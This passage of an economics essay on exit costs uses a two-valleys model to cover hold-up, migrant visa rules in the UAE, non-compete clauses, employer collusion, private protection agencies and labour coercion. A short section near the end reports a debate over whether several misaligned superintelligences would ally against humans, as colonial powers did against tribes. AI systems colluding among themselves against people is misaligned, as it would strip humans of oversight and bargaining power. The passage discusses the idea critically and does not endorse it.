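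An error of that size multiplies the effect of any exit cost. Suppose the second lord takes 15, and a family in the first valley expects only a tenth of the true gain from moving. If its own lord takes T, the family would gain T − 15 by moving but expects to gain (T − 15)/10. It stays as long as the expected gain is no more than the cost of moving, c, so its lord can take up to 15 + 10c. When moving costs 1, he can take 25 instead of the 16 he could take if the family judged the gain correctly. When moving costs 4, he can take 55 instead of 19.

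Jäger and his colleagues estimate that at least 10% of jobs, mostly at low-paying firms, could not continue at present wages if workers knew what they could get elsewhere. This figure relies on a model of how workers and firms would respond, so it is less certain than the survey answers. Those answers suggest that publishing what other employers pay would be a cheap remedy. It would not make changing jobs any easier, but it would show workers that the move is worth making.

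### Good terms for newcomers

Economists use the term *switching costs* for what a customer loses by changing suppliers, such as the time spent learning a new computer system. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) surveys the large literature on them. Once customers have settled in, a firm can charge them more. Firms expect this, so they compete for new customers with introductory offers and price wars.

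Suppose a family will live in one of the two valleys for two years, and moving between them after the first year would cost it 20. In the second year its lord can take 35, for a profit of 20, because the other lord would take 15 and the move would cost the family another 20. Both lords want that profit, so when the family first arrives they bid for it until the first-year take falls to −5, which means the winner covers the full cost of hosting the family and also gives it 5 units of seed. Over the two years he takes −5 + 35 = 30, which equals his cost of hosting the family.

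So the family has lost nothing overall, even though it pays far more than the cost of hosting in the second year. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that this kind of early competition can adequately replace ordinary competition and can even be fiercer. In Catherine the Great's offer of thirty years without dues, the generous terms at least came at the beginning too.

But people born in a valley pay the 35 without ever getting the introductory offer, because the lord gave the seed to their grandparents. The early bidding also does little for people who did not foresee what would follow, or who had to take the first place they could find. And if a lord has to treat everyone alike, he may not bid at all. With 100 settled families paying 35, he would lose 2,000 a year by lowering the take to 15 to attract a few newcomers.

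Other people can also keep someone in place. Farrell and Klemperer discuss network effects, which make a product more valuable to each user when others use it too. Ten families who each gain 12 a year from living near the rest would lose nothing by leaving together, but the first to leave alone would lose 12. Unless they can agree to leave at the same time, their lord can take up to 12 more from each of them.

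### Investments that cannot move

A family can also create its own exit cost by improving the place where it lives. Suppose that moving is free again and both lords take 15. A family could raise its harvest from 100 to 112 by building terraces, which cost 5 a year. It can't take the terraces with it, so it would still keep only 85 if it moved next door. Once the terraces are built, the lord can therefore raise his take to 27. This leaves the family with 80 after the cost of the terraces, compared with 85 if it had not built them.

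Economists call this problem *hold-up* because the partner an investment depends on can demand more once it is made. Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian gave a well-known account of it in 1978, for firms that build equipment useful to only one customer. Here, the family foresees the higher take and doesn't build the terraces, so a gain of 7 a year is lost and the lord gets nothing extra. The loss is easy to miss because he never actually takes more. He would gladly promise to take only 20 if they built, since he would gain 5 and the family 2, but like Olson's ruler he cannot make the promise binding.

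This differs from the earlier case of land, which exists whether or not anyone taxes it. It also gives people a reason to invest in things they can take with them. If the family learned to weave instead and could earn an extra 12 in either valley, the second lord would bid for weavers, and the first would have to let the family keep the gain.

The stronger party also risks losing what it invests. If the lord pays for the weaving lessons, the family may leave for a valley whose lord can offer more because he didn't pay for them. A lord who expects that won't pay for lessons. Some obstacles to leaving may therefore help both sides, at least if the weaker party agreed to them beforehand and got something in return.

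### Farmers with nowhere to go

Irrigation is a large investment of this kind, since a farmer who leaves cannot take the canal with him. *An evolutionary model explaining the Neolithic transition from egalitarianism to leadership* (Powers and Lehmann, 2014) uses it as the main example of how people who could once leave an overbearing leader came to live under despots. Despotism is hard to explain by force alone, because hunter-gatherers often united against anyone who tried to dominate them, and a leader could not pay for soldiers until he controlled a surplus.

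Their computer simulation follows people in 50 places over many generations. Some people prefer to have a leader, and in each generation one of them becomes the leader in each place. People who work together may produce a surplus. Their chance of success falls as the group grows, but it falls more slowly with a leader. In one version, a group of 20 succeeds 82% of the time with a leader and 14% without one. A group of 80 succeeds 45% of the time with a leader and almost never without one.

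The leader keeps part of the surplus and uses it to raise more children. The rest lets the group grow. Each follower's child has a limit on how much taking it will tolerate, and it moves elsewhere if the leader took more. Some die on the way, and the probability of dying is the exit cost. Children inherit their parents' preferences with occasional random changes, so preferences that lead to more surviving children become more common.

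When leaders greatly improve the chance of a surplus, the preference for having a leader spreads without coercion, because a follower who gets part of a frequent surplus does better than a member of a leaderless group who gets a full share of a rare one. How much the leader keeps then depends on the danger of leaving. If nobody dies on the way, followers who leave readily do well, and leaders have to share most of the surplus to keep them. If one in five dies, followers who tolerate more do better than those who leave, and leaders evolve to keep much more. Followers' tolerance and the amount leaders keep rise together across the whole range of risks.

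The refuge also shrinks as the group grows. At first, people who want no leader can live nearby on their own. But the surplus feeds more followers, who take up the land the others would need. In simulations, hierarchy lasted when the surplus added many people, but spread and then collapsed when it added few. In the running example, the take rises both because c has gone up and because the hills are now worth less than 40.

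Powers and Lehmann found the same broad pattern when they changed several of their assumptions. Still, they built the model to show that this path is possible, and its followers cannot organise a revolt. Powers and Lehmann represent followers' ability to resist by choosing the maximum advantage a leader can gain.

They support the story with archaeological cases. At the Purrón Dam in Mexico, a group that wanted to lead built an irrigation system that other farmers needed. The population grew, the leaders organised the building of a larger dam, and the elite began trading the surplus for luxury goods. Estimates of population density also fit this account. Hunter-gatherers usually lived at less than 0.1 person per square mile, early farmers who relied on rain at about 4, and early irrigation farmers at 6 to 25.

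The geographical part of the argument goes back to the anthropologist Robert Carneiro's *A Theory of the Origin of the State* (1970), which proposed that states arose where mountains, deserts or sea enclosed good farmland. As the population grew, villages fought over land, and losers who couldn't move away had to stay and pay tribute to the winners. Carneiro contrasted the narrow valleys of Peru, where early states formed, with the Amazon basin, where the losers had plenty of other land to farm. Powers, in Live Science's *Origins of Hierarchy*, adds that leaving a Peruvian valley meant a dangerous mountain crossing, while the Amazon stayed more egalitarian even after farming began. Robert Allen made a similar argument about Egypt, where the desert on both sides of the Nile let the pharaohs take a large share of the harvest.

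A few contrasting regions cannot establish the theory, because Peru and the Amazon differ in much besides how easily people could leave. Archaeologists have also found large networks of ancient settlements in parts of the Amazon, which makes the contrast less clear. Laura Mayoral and Ola Olsson's *Floods, Droughts, and Environmental Circumscription in Early State Development* (2024) offers a better test by following one state, ancient Egypt, as the value of leaving it changed. They used ancient climate records to estimate the Nile's floods and the rainfall in the lands around the valley between 2685 and 750 BCE. The theory predicts that the pharaohs would grow weaker when more rain made it easier to live outside the valley. Wetter periods there were indeed associated with a decline in the state's power and, after a delay, with less stable rule.

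Evidence from southern Iraq supports a different view, that early governments began by being useful. *The Economic Origins of Government* (2023), by Robert Allen, Mattia Bertazzini and Leander Heldring, studies places where a river had changed course. Farmers left behind by the river needed canals, which they could not build alone, and their land was a poorer target for anyone who wanted to seize its harvest. States formed in those places, and people there dug canals and paid tribute. These findings need not contradict the Egyptian result, which concerns how much an existing state could take and how long its rulers lasted. In the simulation, too, leaders first have to offer something, and the cost of leaving determines how much they can keep.

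### Leaving without savings

A poor family may be trapped even when there is no desert to cross. Suppose it now keeps 40 units of food a year and could keep 85 in the next valley, but would need 20 to last until its first harvest there. If it has 20 stored, it can move and will recover them within the first year, but if its barn is empty, it cannot go, however much it would gain. The formula for the exit limit leaves this out because it adds up losses and gains over many years, which works only if people can get through the early losses to reach the later gains.

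The lord can influence how much families save. If a family needs 38 to live and keeps 40, it can save 2 a year and leave after ten years. If the lord takes 2 more, it can never save enough to leave. Heavy taking can therefore trap families, as can a bad harvest. A lord who understands this may raise his take just enough to prevent saving, even when his families know exactly how much better off they would be under a neighboring lord.

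Borrowing could solve the problem, since the gain from moving would soon repay a loan of 20. But a lender has to worry that the family will leave again without paying. The second lord might advance the food himself if the family agrees to stay until it has worked off the debt, but the family would then face a new exit cost. Many poor Europeans paid for their passage to colonial America with several years of bound labour. Migrants to the Persian Gulf today often borrow to pay the brokers who find them jobs, and with that debt they can hardly afford to quit and go home. CDEP's *Unraveling the Market Structure Behind International Migration*, a project summary from a research centre at Columbia University, gives a preliminary estimate that brokers take 25% of what a migrant earns in two years in the United Arab Emirates.

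### A reform in the United Arab Emirates

Migrants make up about 96% of the private workforce in the United Arab Emirates, and most come from South Asia. Before 2011, each migrant worker's visa tied him to one employer, usually for three years. When the contract ended, he could renew it, but to work for anyone else he needed his employer's written permission, called a No-Objection Certificate. Without it, he had to leave the country for at least six months. Some employers reportedly charged large sums for the certificate. From January 2011, workers whose contracts had ended could change employers without the certificate.

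Naidu, Nyarko and Wang (2015), in *Worker Mobility in a Global Labor Market*, measured the effect by combining the labour ministry's contract records with monthly payroll data on 427,265 workers at about 20,000 firms. They compared each worker's pay in the three months before his contract ended with his pay in the three months after, then compared these changes between contracts that ended before the reform and those that ended after it. Workers whose contracts ended just after the reform had signed them about three years earlier, before any serious discussion of it.

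Before the reform, pay did not rise when a contract ended, but afterward it rose by about 11%. Pay is visible only for workers who remain in the data, so this estimate could be misleading if the reform changed which workers left. Under extreme assumptions about the missing workers, the increase could be as small as 3% or as large as 18%.

Very few workers used their new freedom. The monthly rate of changing employers at the end of a contract more than doubled but stayed below 1%, and about 97% of the workers in the sample never changed employers. The pay of those who stayed rose by about as much as the average. Workers also became more likely to stay with their firm, because fewer of them went home. These results fit the exit limit well. Employers raised pay to keep workers who could now go elsewhere, so few had to leave. Better matches between workers and jobs cannot explain much of the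 increase in pay, because so few workers changed jobs.

Naidu and colleagues also estimated how much of a worker's product the employers had been keeping. An employer who has to pay all his workers alike holds pay down, because a raise that keeps one more worker also goes to everyone who would have stayed anyway. If 1% more pay increases the number who stay by e%, the employer does best to pay e/(1 + e) of what an extra worker adds. The estimates of e are 1.27 before the reform and 2.7 after it, which imply pay of 56% and 73% of that amount. The 73% figure is less reliable. An 11% raise would lift pay from 56 to about 62, which is 73% of what an extra worker adds only if that amount had fallen from 100 to 85. It might fall somewhat when firms keep more workers, but a 15% drop seems large.

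The reform was worse for people who had not yet arrived. For each standard step up in the number of contracts expiring after the reform, firms hired about 2% fewer new migrants and paid new recruits about 3% less. This evidence is weaker than that on existing workers, and the fall in pay was not statistically significant in some samples. The abstract of the published version, *Monopsony Power in Migrant Labor Markets* (Naidu, Nyarko and Wang, 2016), reports effects in the same directions for both groups.

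The two-year family explains part of this. A lord who could take 35 in the second year gave newcomers 5 in the first. If moving becomes free, he can take only 15 in the second year, so he also asks for 15 in the first. Recruits who expect better pay later will similarly accept less at the start. Firms also need fewer recruits when their experienced workers stay. A recruit who is still hired may do as well over several years as before, but someone no firm hires loses the whole gain from migrating. The economist Glen Weyl has argued that the Gulf states' restrictions are desirable for this reason, given how much more migrants earn there than at home. The results show a trade-off, but the measured fall in hiring is small compared with the raise for existing workers, and the trade-off does not imply that employers need a veto over where people work next.

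### Promises not to join a competitor

Workers who need no visa may also have given up their best alternatives by signing a *non-compete clause*, which forbids them to join or start a competing business for some time after leaving. A hairdresser with such a clause can still quit, but may have to change occupation or move to another city. Lawyers once associated these clauses mainly with executives and engineers, but Naidu and colleagues note that they have spread to low-skilled jobs in the United States.

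Employers defend noncompete clauses as an answer to hold-up, because a firm that trains a worker or shares its customer list with him may lose the investment to a competitor. This argument has some support. Evan Starr found in 2019 that firms provide more training in American states that enforce the clauses more strictly. But he also found that wages there were lower, so the workers do not seem to have received much of the benefit.

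Bans on the clauses provide a more direct test. Oregon banned most non-competes for hourly workers in 2008. Michael Lipsitz and Starr, in *Low-Wage Workers and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (2022), found that hourly wages rose by 2% to 3% on average and that workers changed jobs more often. Only a minority of these workers had signed a clause. If the whole gain went to those who had, their pay rose by 14% to 21%, but Lipsitz and Starr think the true effect on them was smaller because the ban probably raised other workers' pay too.

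Matthew Johnson, Kurt Lavetti and Michael Lipsitz found signs of such wider effects in *The Labor Market Effects of Legal Restrictions on Worker Mobility* (2023), which studied changes in noncompete law across many states. Stricter enforcement lowered earnings and made workers change jobs less often, even just across the border in states whose law had not changed. Employers who cannot hire a competitor's staff have less reason to advertise good terms, and this hurts everyone who might have applied. The US Federal Trade Commission adopted a nationwide ban on noncompetes in 2024, which would have tested this on a much larger scale, but a federal court struck it down before it took effect.

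## When powerful agents agree not to compete

A non-compete clause needs the worker's signature, but employers can get much the same result without his consent by agreeing not to hire one another's staff. This is *collusion*, an open or tacit agreement among takers not to attract one another's people.

Families can move freely between the two valleys, and each family costs its lord 15 a year, so undercutting brought the take down to 15. If both lords ask for 60 instead, families gain nothing by moving next door, and only the option of leaving for the hills keeps the take from rising further. With 100 families, the agreement brings the lords 4,500 a year after costs. No court will enforce the agreement, so it lasts only if each lord does better by keeping it.

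### When the agreement holds

Suppose each lord has 50 families and earns 2,250 a year. If one lord asks for slightly less than 60, all the families move to him and he earns almost 4,500 that year. The other lord then stops trusting him, both return to undercutting, and neither earns anything afterwards. By cheating, a lord gains almost 2,250 now and loses 2,250 in every later year.

His choice depends on his *discount factor*, written δ, which is the value he places today on one unit of next year's income. An income of 1 a year, starting now and never ending, is worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − δ). If n lords share a yearly gain of G equally, the agreement is worth G/n × 1/(1 − δ) to each of them, while a breach is worth G once. Each lord keeps to the agreement as long as

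G/n × 1/(1 − δ) ≥ G

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

| Lords | Each earns a year | Extra income from a breach | Lowest discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,250 | 2,250 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 900 | 3,600 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 450 | 4,050 | 0.90 |

Collusion is harder with more lords because each has a smaller share to lose by breaking the agreement and more families to win from the others. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) derive the same condition for firms that keep prices high, perhaps without ever discussing them. If the discount factor reflects only the interest rate, two firms can collude at rates up to 100% a year, but ten can collude only at rates up to about 11%.

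G drops out of the condition, so a take of 60 is no harder to sustain than a take of 30. Lords who are patient enough to collude at all can take as much as possible without driving people to the hills. Ivaldi and colleagues warn that this all-or-nothing result is specific to the simplest model. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that the lords will collude, because even very patient lords could keep undercutting each other forever.

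Patience made Olson's settled bandit take less, but here it harms the families because patient lords are more likely to keep their agreements not to compete. A lord who expects a coup within the year has little reason to honour an agreement with his neighbour. He may offer newcomers excellent terms, but he is also the lord most likely to seize their ox.

If the shares are unequal, the lord with the smallest share is the most likely to cheat. A lord with 20 of the 100 families needs a discount factor of at least 0.8 to keep to the agreement, the same as if he were one of five equal lords. His larger neighbour may therefore do better by letting him have more families.

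### What makes collusion easier or harder

Lords can collude more easily when they change their terms often, because punishment comes sooner. If they can change terms only once every T years, a lord who undercuts keeps all the families for T years before his neighbour can respond. Collusion between two lords then requires δ to be at least 0.5 to the power 1/T, which is about 0.87 if terms last five years and 0.98 if they last thirty, as Catherine the Great's did. Long contracts can therefore protect people from collusion as well as from a lord who changes his mind after they have planted an orchard. Ivaldi and colleagues describe how the US government bought vaccines in bulk for a similar reason. Large, rare orders gave each manufacturer more to gain from a single low bid and delayed any retaliation.

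The lords also have to notice when one of them breaks the agreement. Suppose 100 migrant families come each spring to find a valley for the year, but floods keep them all away in one year out of five. A lord with no families can't tell whether the road was flooded or his neighbour undercut him. If he overlooks empty years, his neighbour can cheat and blame the floods, so he has to answer every empty year with a spell of undercutting, even if he suspects that nobody has cheated. With a discount factor of 0.9, a two-year spell is long enough to deter cheating. If floods come in two years out of five, the spell has to last eight years, and if they come in at least half of all years, the lords cannot collude at all. Families who arrive during a spell keep 85 instead of 40.

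Secret offers create the same difficulty. A lord who publicly asks for 60 can privately offer a good weaver 30, and his neighbour may learn only that the weaver has gone. When lords collude, secrecy can help at least the families who receive such offers. But when lords were independent and families could not see the terms elsewhere, even a small cost of moving let the lords take 61.

This complicates the suggestion that publishing what other employers pay would cheaply help workers who underestimate their alternatives. Employers who had agreed to hold pay down could use the same figures to see who had broken the agreement. According to Ivaldi and colleagues, figures for individual firms help colluding firms more than industry totals do, though even detailed figures may be of little use to them after a long delay. Publishing average pay by occupation, some months late, would probably give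 workers most of the information they need without revealing what any one employer pays.

Newcomers weaken an agreement even before they arrive. Suppose a third lord has an even chance each year of opening a valley for that year and asking for only 15. The first two earn nothing in such a year whether or not they have kept their agreement, so each has less to lose by cheating. The lowest discount factor at which they can collude rises from 0.5 to 0.67, the same as if a third lord had joined the agreement permanently.

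Collusion is also harder to sustain when people suddenly become more valuable. Suppose good and bad years are equally likely, and each family brings in 50% more than usual in a good year and 50% less in a bad one. The lords are most likely to cheat in a good year, because the gain is unusually large while a cheater loses only the average profits of later years. Two lords now need a discount factor of at least 0.6 to keep colluding. After the Black Death, empty land made each tenant unusually valuable, which may help explain why English landlords took in one another's runaways. There were also far too many landlords for an informal agreement, since even a hundred would have needed a discount factor of at least 0.99.

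### Agreements in Silicon Valley

Takers can detect breaches more easily if they agree on conduct, such as recruiting, instead of terms, such as pay. A private pay rise is hard to detect, but a worker who gets a call from a competitor's recruiter may mention it to his boss. In the 2000s, Apple, Google and several other technology companies promised not to recruit one another's staff. *Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley* (Gibson, 2024) studies how these illegal agreements affected pay.

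The companies enforced their agreements not to compete quickly. In an exchange that Gibson quotes in his slides, Steve Jobs of Apple complained to Eric Schmidt of Google about a recruiter who had contacted an Apple employee. Schmidt apologised and wrote that the recruiter would be "terminated within the hour", and Jobs replied with a smiley face.

The US Department of Justice began investigating in 2009. Gibson compared salaries at the colluding companies with those at other technology companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Cisco, before and after the investigation. His data came from Glassdoor, a website where employees report their pay. He found that the agreements had lowered salaries at the colluding companies by 5.6% on average and had also reduced stock bonuses and job satisfaction. The Upjohn Institute's *Tech industry 'no-poach' agreements hurt worker pay and satisfaction* puts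 the loss at about $28,000 per worker over five years.

The size of this effect is surprising because the Silicon Valley workers could still go to Microsoft or Amazon, and 88% had a degree. In the two valleys, an agreement between two lords would achieve nothing if families could move freely to a third lord outside it. The Silicon Valley workers could also apply directly to a colluding company, although some agreements made it harder to get hired that way. A likely reason for the loss is that people with jobs learn what they could earn elsewhere partly from recruiters' calls. The German workers who thought other employers would pay about the same as their own had probably received few such calls.

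The estimate assumes that pay at the two groups of companies would otherwise have moved together, which is uncertain because the investigation began during a recession. It may also be too low. The agreements could have lowered salaries at Microsoft and Amazon too, by reducing the pressure on them to pay well, and the comparison would miss that harm. Changes in American non-compete laws had similar spillover effects.

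A class action on behalf of 64,000 employees claimed about $3 billion in lost pay, according to *Anticompetitive Employment* (2020). The companies settled for $435 million, about 14% of the Upjohn Institute's minimum estimate of the workers' losses, $3.1 billion. Most of those losses were savings for the companies, so a company that expected to pay this little could profit from colluding even if it was sure to be caught.

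Governments now treat such agreements as cartels. The official British guide *Competing for talent* points out that a manufacturer and a software company may compete for the same engineers even if they never compete for customers, and may break the law if they agree not to hire each other's engineers. In other times and places, governments sided with employers and punished anyone who recruited another employer's workers.

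### Private protection agencies

A government can break up an employers' cartel because it has power over the employers. Some libertarians have proposed *anarcho-capitalism*, a society without a government in which people would buy protection and legal services from private agencies. Customers whose agency overcharged or mistreated them would switch to another. They would depend heavily on this option to leave, since nobody could forbid the agencies from colluding.

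The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that almost everyone in an area would soon end up under one dominant agency or one federation of agencies. When customers of two agencies quarrel, the agencies may fight. If one usually wins, the loser's customers will switch to it. If they are evenly matched, they will tire of fighting and agree to let a common judge decide. The freedom to leave speeds up this consolidation, because customers want an agency strong enough to protect them from the others.

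Cowen (1992), in *Law as a Public Good*, argued that protection agencies able to share a judge could also form a cartel. He called protection a *network industry*, in which a firm needs its competitors' cooperation to do business. Caplan (1993), in *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"*, explains this with credit cards. A supermarket can cut its prices without asking other supermarkets, but a bank that issues Visa cards depends on the Visa network. Similarly, an agency that the others refuse to deal with has no peaceful way to settle its customers' disputes. The network could refuse to admit newcomers and expel any member that cut its prices, preventing the two things that usually break cartels.

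Collusion is easier to sustain if customers fear dealing with an expelled agency. If one of five equal agencies undercut the rest, it would normally win all the customers, so collusion requires a discount factor of at least 0.8. If this fear limited it to 40% of customers, a discount factor of 0.5 would be enough. If it could win no more than the fifth it already had, the agreement would hold however impatient the agencies were.

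The economist David Friedman, a leading advocate of private protection, replied in *Law as a Private Good* (1994). According to Cowen's *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy*, Friedman thought that an outlaw agency, one that settled its disputes by force, would lose customers without any organised action against it. He also expected there to be too many agencies for collusion to work. Cowen answered that an agency might attract many customers by promising never to hand over a guilty one. He thought that only joint action by the other agencies could stop it, and that the same joint action could stop an agency that cut its prices. On the number of agencies, he pointed out that a country may have many police forces but few independent authorities with the final word in a dispute.

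Caplan thought Cowen had treated two kinds of boycott as one. An agency needs no persuading to avoid outlaws, because dealing with them could get its staff killed. But if it refuses to deal with an honest competitor that merely charges less, it gives up useful business for the benefit of the whole industry, and each agency would rather leave that sacrifice to the others. In *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation*, Caplan and Stringham (2003) centre their reply on this distinction between cooperation that enforces itself and cooperation that does not.

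Caplan also doubted that agencies would depend much on a network. Most crime is local, so twenty agencies in Los Angeles could make agreements in pairs. They would earn much of their income from patrols and building security, which require nobody else's cooperation. If he is right, an expelled agency could still win most of the customers, and collusion would be about as hard as in other industries. Rival networks might also compete, as Visa and Mastercard do.

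Cowen and Sutter (2005), in *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy*, concede that collusion takes more organisation than settling disputes. But they argue that settling disputes already takes a good deal, since the agencies have to choose judges, agree on rules and decide who may join. Suppose the agencies vote to exclude a newcomer called Young Guns and to demand that it back down in every dispute. A member in a dispute with Young Guns could avoid a fight by settling quietly. But if it gives way, the other agencies may expel it from the network and its customers may leave for a tougher agency, so standing firm may be in its own interest. Cowen and Sutter accept that the agencies might not be able to fix prices at first, because members would still be tempted to undercut one another.

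The two sides disagree about whether an agency gains or loses by refusing to deal with an honest newcomer. If it gains, the network can easily keep newcomers out, and customers eventually have nowhere else to go. If it loses, some member will eventually settle with the newcomer, and others will follow. Cowen and Sutter's assumption that the agency gains seems more plausible where disputes often turn violent and customers want an agency that will fight for them, while Caplan's seems more plausible where disputes are rare and mostly about money.

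The historical examples don't settle the matter. Medieval merchants' best defence against rulers who seized their goods was to boycott the ruler's city. But a boycott made trading with the city more profitable for anyone who broke it, so the merchants formed guilds that could expel members who did. Cowen and Sutter note that these guilds made the threat to leave effective, but often went on to keep out competitors. In another of their examples, American colleges formed an association in the early 1900s to make football less violent. It later limited what colleges could give their players, and a rival association did not undo the limits. Courts and state laws have loosened them since 2021, but a society without a state would have neither.

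New England's banks are a counterexample. Many of them exchanged one another's notes in the nineteenth century through a system run by the Suffolk Bank of Boston. Members who disliked its rules founded a rival, which opened in 1858, and many of the Suffolk's clients switched to it.

As their broadest evidence that cooperating to coerce is easy, Cowen and Sutter cite the existence of governments everywhere. This is weak evidence for their own mechanism, because many governments began with conquest, as in Konrad and Skaperdas's model of competing lords. Liberty Matters' *Competition and Cartelization* argues that, however governments began, elites without a state have a reason to create one if it would help them prey on people together.

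Hanson (2000), in *Law as a Regulated Private Good*, agrees with Friedman that outlaw agencies would lose customers even without much coordination, and with Caplan that the network might be weak. But he thinks even a small chance of severe collusion is too great a risk. He proposes private agencies under a central government that would only defend the country and prevent collusion. People would depend on public opinion to keep that government from doing more.

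### Several powerful AI systems

Some writers on artificial intelligence debate in similar terms whether humans would be safer among several superintelligences, systems far more capable than people, than under one. In a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that they probably would be. If each system had a one-in-ten chance of sharing human values, humans would have a one-in-ten chance of an ally under a single system, but could expect about ten allies among a hundred. Humans might also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that lasting conflict between the systems could reverse this conclusion.

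The 2023 forum essay *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that powerful agents bargain more easily with one another than with weak ones. It imagines a tribe that tries to play two colonial powers off against each other. The powers hate each other more than they hate the tribe, but they meet each other far more often and have more to trade. When one power learns what the tribe has offered its rival, it makes the rival a better offer, and the two powers reach a deal at the tribe's expense.

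A commenter replied that colonial powers often fought each other, and that a tribe's fate depended partly on which power it joined. The commenter also expected systems that partly shared human values to form a coalition with humans. The essay's author asked in return how often colonised people had ended up better off.

These arguments rely on analogy and thought experiments and have no experimental support. The essay is most persuasive if humans have little that the systems could not get more easily from one another. If human help could decide a contest between the systems, humans would be more like the weak state whose support two stronger rivals both needed, at least until the rivals agreed to divide that state between them.

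## When powerful agents block the way out

Lords who collude leave the roads open and stop making offers. A lord can also make it harder to leave, whether or not his rival cooperates. In the example where families know what the second lord takes and moving costs them c a year, the first lord can take up to 15 + c. If he raises c from 10 to 40, the most he can take rises from 25 to 55. He gains from posting guards in the pass or imposing a heavy penalty for leaving as long as this costs him less than 30 a year per family.

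A lord with 50 families gains 1,500 a year by blocking their way out. A gatehouse in a narrow pass might cost 600 a year and be well worth it, while patrols along an open plain might cost 3,000. A lord with ten families would gain only 300, so the gatehouse would not pay. With 50 families and a gatehouse, the families lose 1,500 and the lord keeps 900, because the other 600 is spent on guarding the pass, which produces nothing for either side.

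The lord can also ruin the place the families would go, or punish the rival who takes them in. Landowners have often persuaded the state to do these things for them.

### Guns and effort

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, model an employer who can spend money on making refusal painful. They call this spending "guns", though it also covers guards, confiscated identity papers and friendly courts. A worker who turns down the job suffers a punishment worth g before he escapes to the best life he can find elsewhere, which is worth ū. He accepts the job if

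expected pay − expected punishment on the job − cost of effort ≥ ū − g

Economists call this the participation constraint. It works like the exit limit, with g in place of the cost of moving, except that the employer sets g.

The employer cannot see how hard the worker tries, only whether the harvest is good or bad. More effort makes a good harvest more likely. The worker owns nothing, so the employer can't fine him after a bad harvest but can hurt him. The employer does best with a contract that pays the worker after a good harvest and punishes him after a bad one.

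Each unit of threat lets the employer cut the reward for a good harvest by one unit, so a threat saves him more when good harvests are frequent. Suppose a threat of size g costs him g²/80 a year, so that one more unit costs about g/40. He buys 20 units if half of all harvests are good, and 36 if nine in ten are. Since more effort makes good harvests more frequent, an employer who wants more effort buys more guns. The guns make effort cheaper for him, so he asks for still more.

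In the model, an employer buys fewer guns when his worker has a better alternative. He has to pay such a worker more for every good harvest, so he settles for less effort and fewer good harvests. With fewer good harvests to pay for, each gun saves him less. The worker gains from both the better alternative and the smaller threat.

This result depends on effort being hard to enforce. In the valleys, where every family harvests 100 for certain, one more unit of c is worth exactly one unit to the lord, however good life is in the next valley. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that if employers could dictate effort, or fine workers without limit, the amount of coercion would not respond to workers' alternatives.

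Guns always make the two sides worse off in total. Each unit of threat leaves the worker one unit worse off whatever the harvest, but it saves the employer one unit only when the harvest is good, and he has to pay for the guns. Output may still rise, because coerced people work harder. But threats can push effort past the point where the extra harvest is worth the added hardship for the worker. High productivity is therefore not a sign of efficiency in the model, although the economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman took it as one when they found that slaves in the American South were highly productive.

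A productive employer also makes a coerced worker worse off, because the employer wants more effort from him and so buys more guns. For the same reason, a market in slaves harms the slaves by moving them to the most productive owners. Portable skills, such as the family's weaving, protect a worker in a second way here, by making him less profitable to threaten. Skills that only his present employer can use lead that employer to buy more guns.

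Employers also help one another without any agreement. A runaway may escape one armed employer only to end up with another. If the chance of this is γ, the typical threat is G and a free life is worth ũ, the worker's alternative is worth

ū = ũ − G × γ/(1 − γ)

Each unit of threat elsewhere lowers the value of running away by one unit if the chance of ending up with another armed employer is one in two, and by three units if the chance is three in four.

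### When workers become scarce

The economist Evsey Domar argued in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970) that scarce labour leads landowners to enslave or enserf people. If land is plentiful, free peasants can farm for themselves, so a landowner has to pay them nearly everything they produce. He can live off their work only if he stops them from leaving. Domar's argument seems to fit the Caribbean, where Europeans brought in slaves after the native population had collapsed. Some historians held that scarcity had freed the serfs of western Europe, because towns and rival landlords wanted their labour.

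Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model contains both effects. When there are fewer workers, less food reaches the market and its price rises, so each good harvest is worth more and the employer buys more guns. Workers also become more valuable in towns and on free farms, so their alternatives improve and he buys fewer. His choice depends on the gap between the two values. If P is the price, x the size of a good harvest and ũ the value of a free life, a fall in the number of workers increases coercion when

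rise in P × x > rise in ũ

and reduces it when the alternative rises by more. These are the direct effects of scarcity, before employers change what they do.

Suppose threats cost the same as before, and effort that brings a good harvest with probability a costs the worker −20 ln(1 − a), which rises without limit as a approaches 1. A plague then kills many workers in two regions. One region has few towns, so life elsewhere gets no better, while in the other the towns compete for people.

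| | Good harvest is worth | Life elsewhere is worth | Gap | Chance of a good harvest | Size of threat | Worker is left with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plague | 100 | 35 | 65 | 71% | 28.4 | 6.6 |
| After, few towns | 110 | 35 | 75 | 74% | 29.7 | 5.3 |
| After, strong towns | 105 | 45 | 60 | 69% | 27.5 | 17.5 |

Where there are few towns, the worker ends up a little worse off even though his harvests have become more valuable. Where towns are strong, he gains almost 11, slightly more than the 10 by which his alternative improved.

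This could explain an old puzzle about Europe. After the Black Death, serfdom declined in the west, but in much of the east landlords tied peasants down more tightly than before. The historian Robert Brenner argued in 1976 that population alone could not explain such opposite outcomes. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that western peasants had towns to go to, while eastern towns were few and weak. Western demand also kept the price of eastern grain high. The explanation is plausible, but they do not test it, and western and eastern Europe differed in many other ways.

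Scarcity of workers can also weaken coercion by leaving guards idle. If an employer has to hire guards before he knows whether he will find workers, and half of his places stay empty, he spends twice as much on guards per worker as he would with every place filled. The lord with ten families had the same problem, because he had to spread the cost of his gatehouse over only those ten.

### Serfs in Bohemia and Estonia

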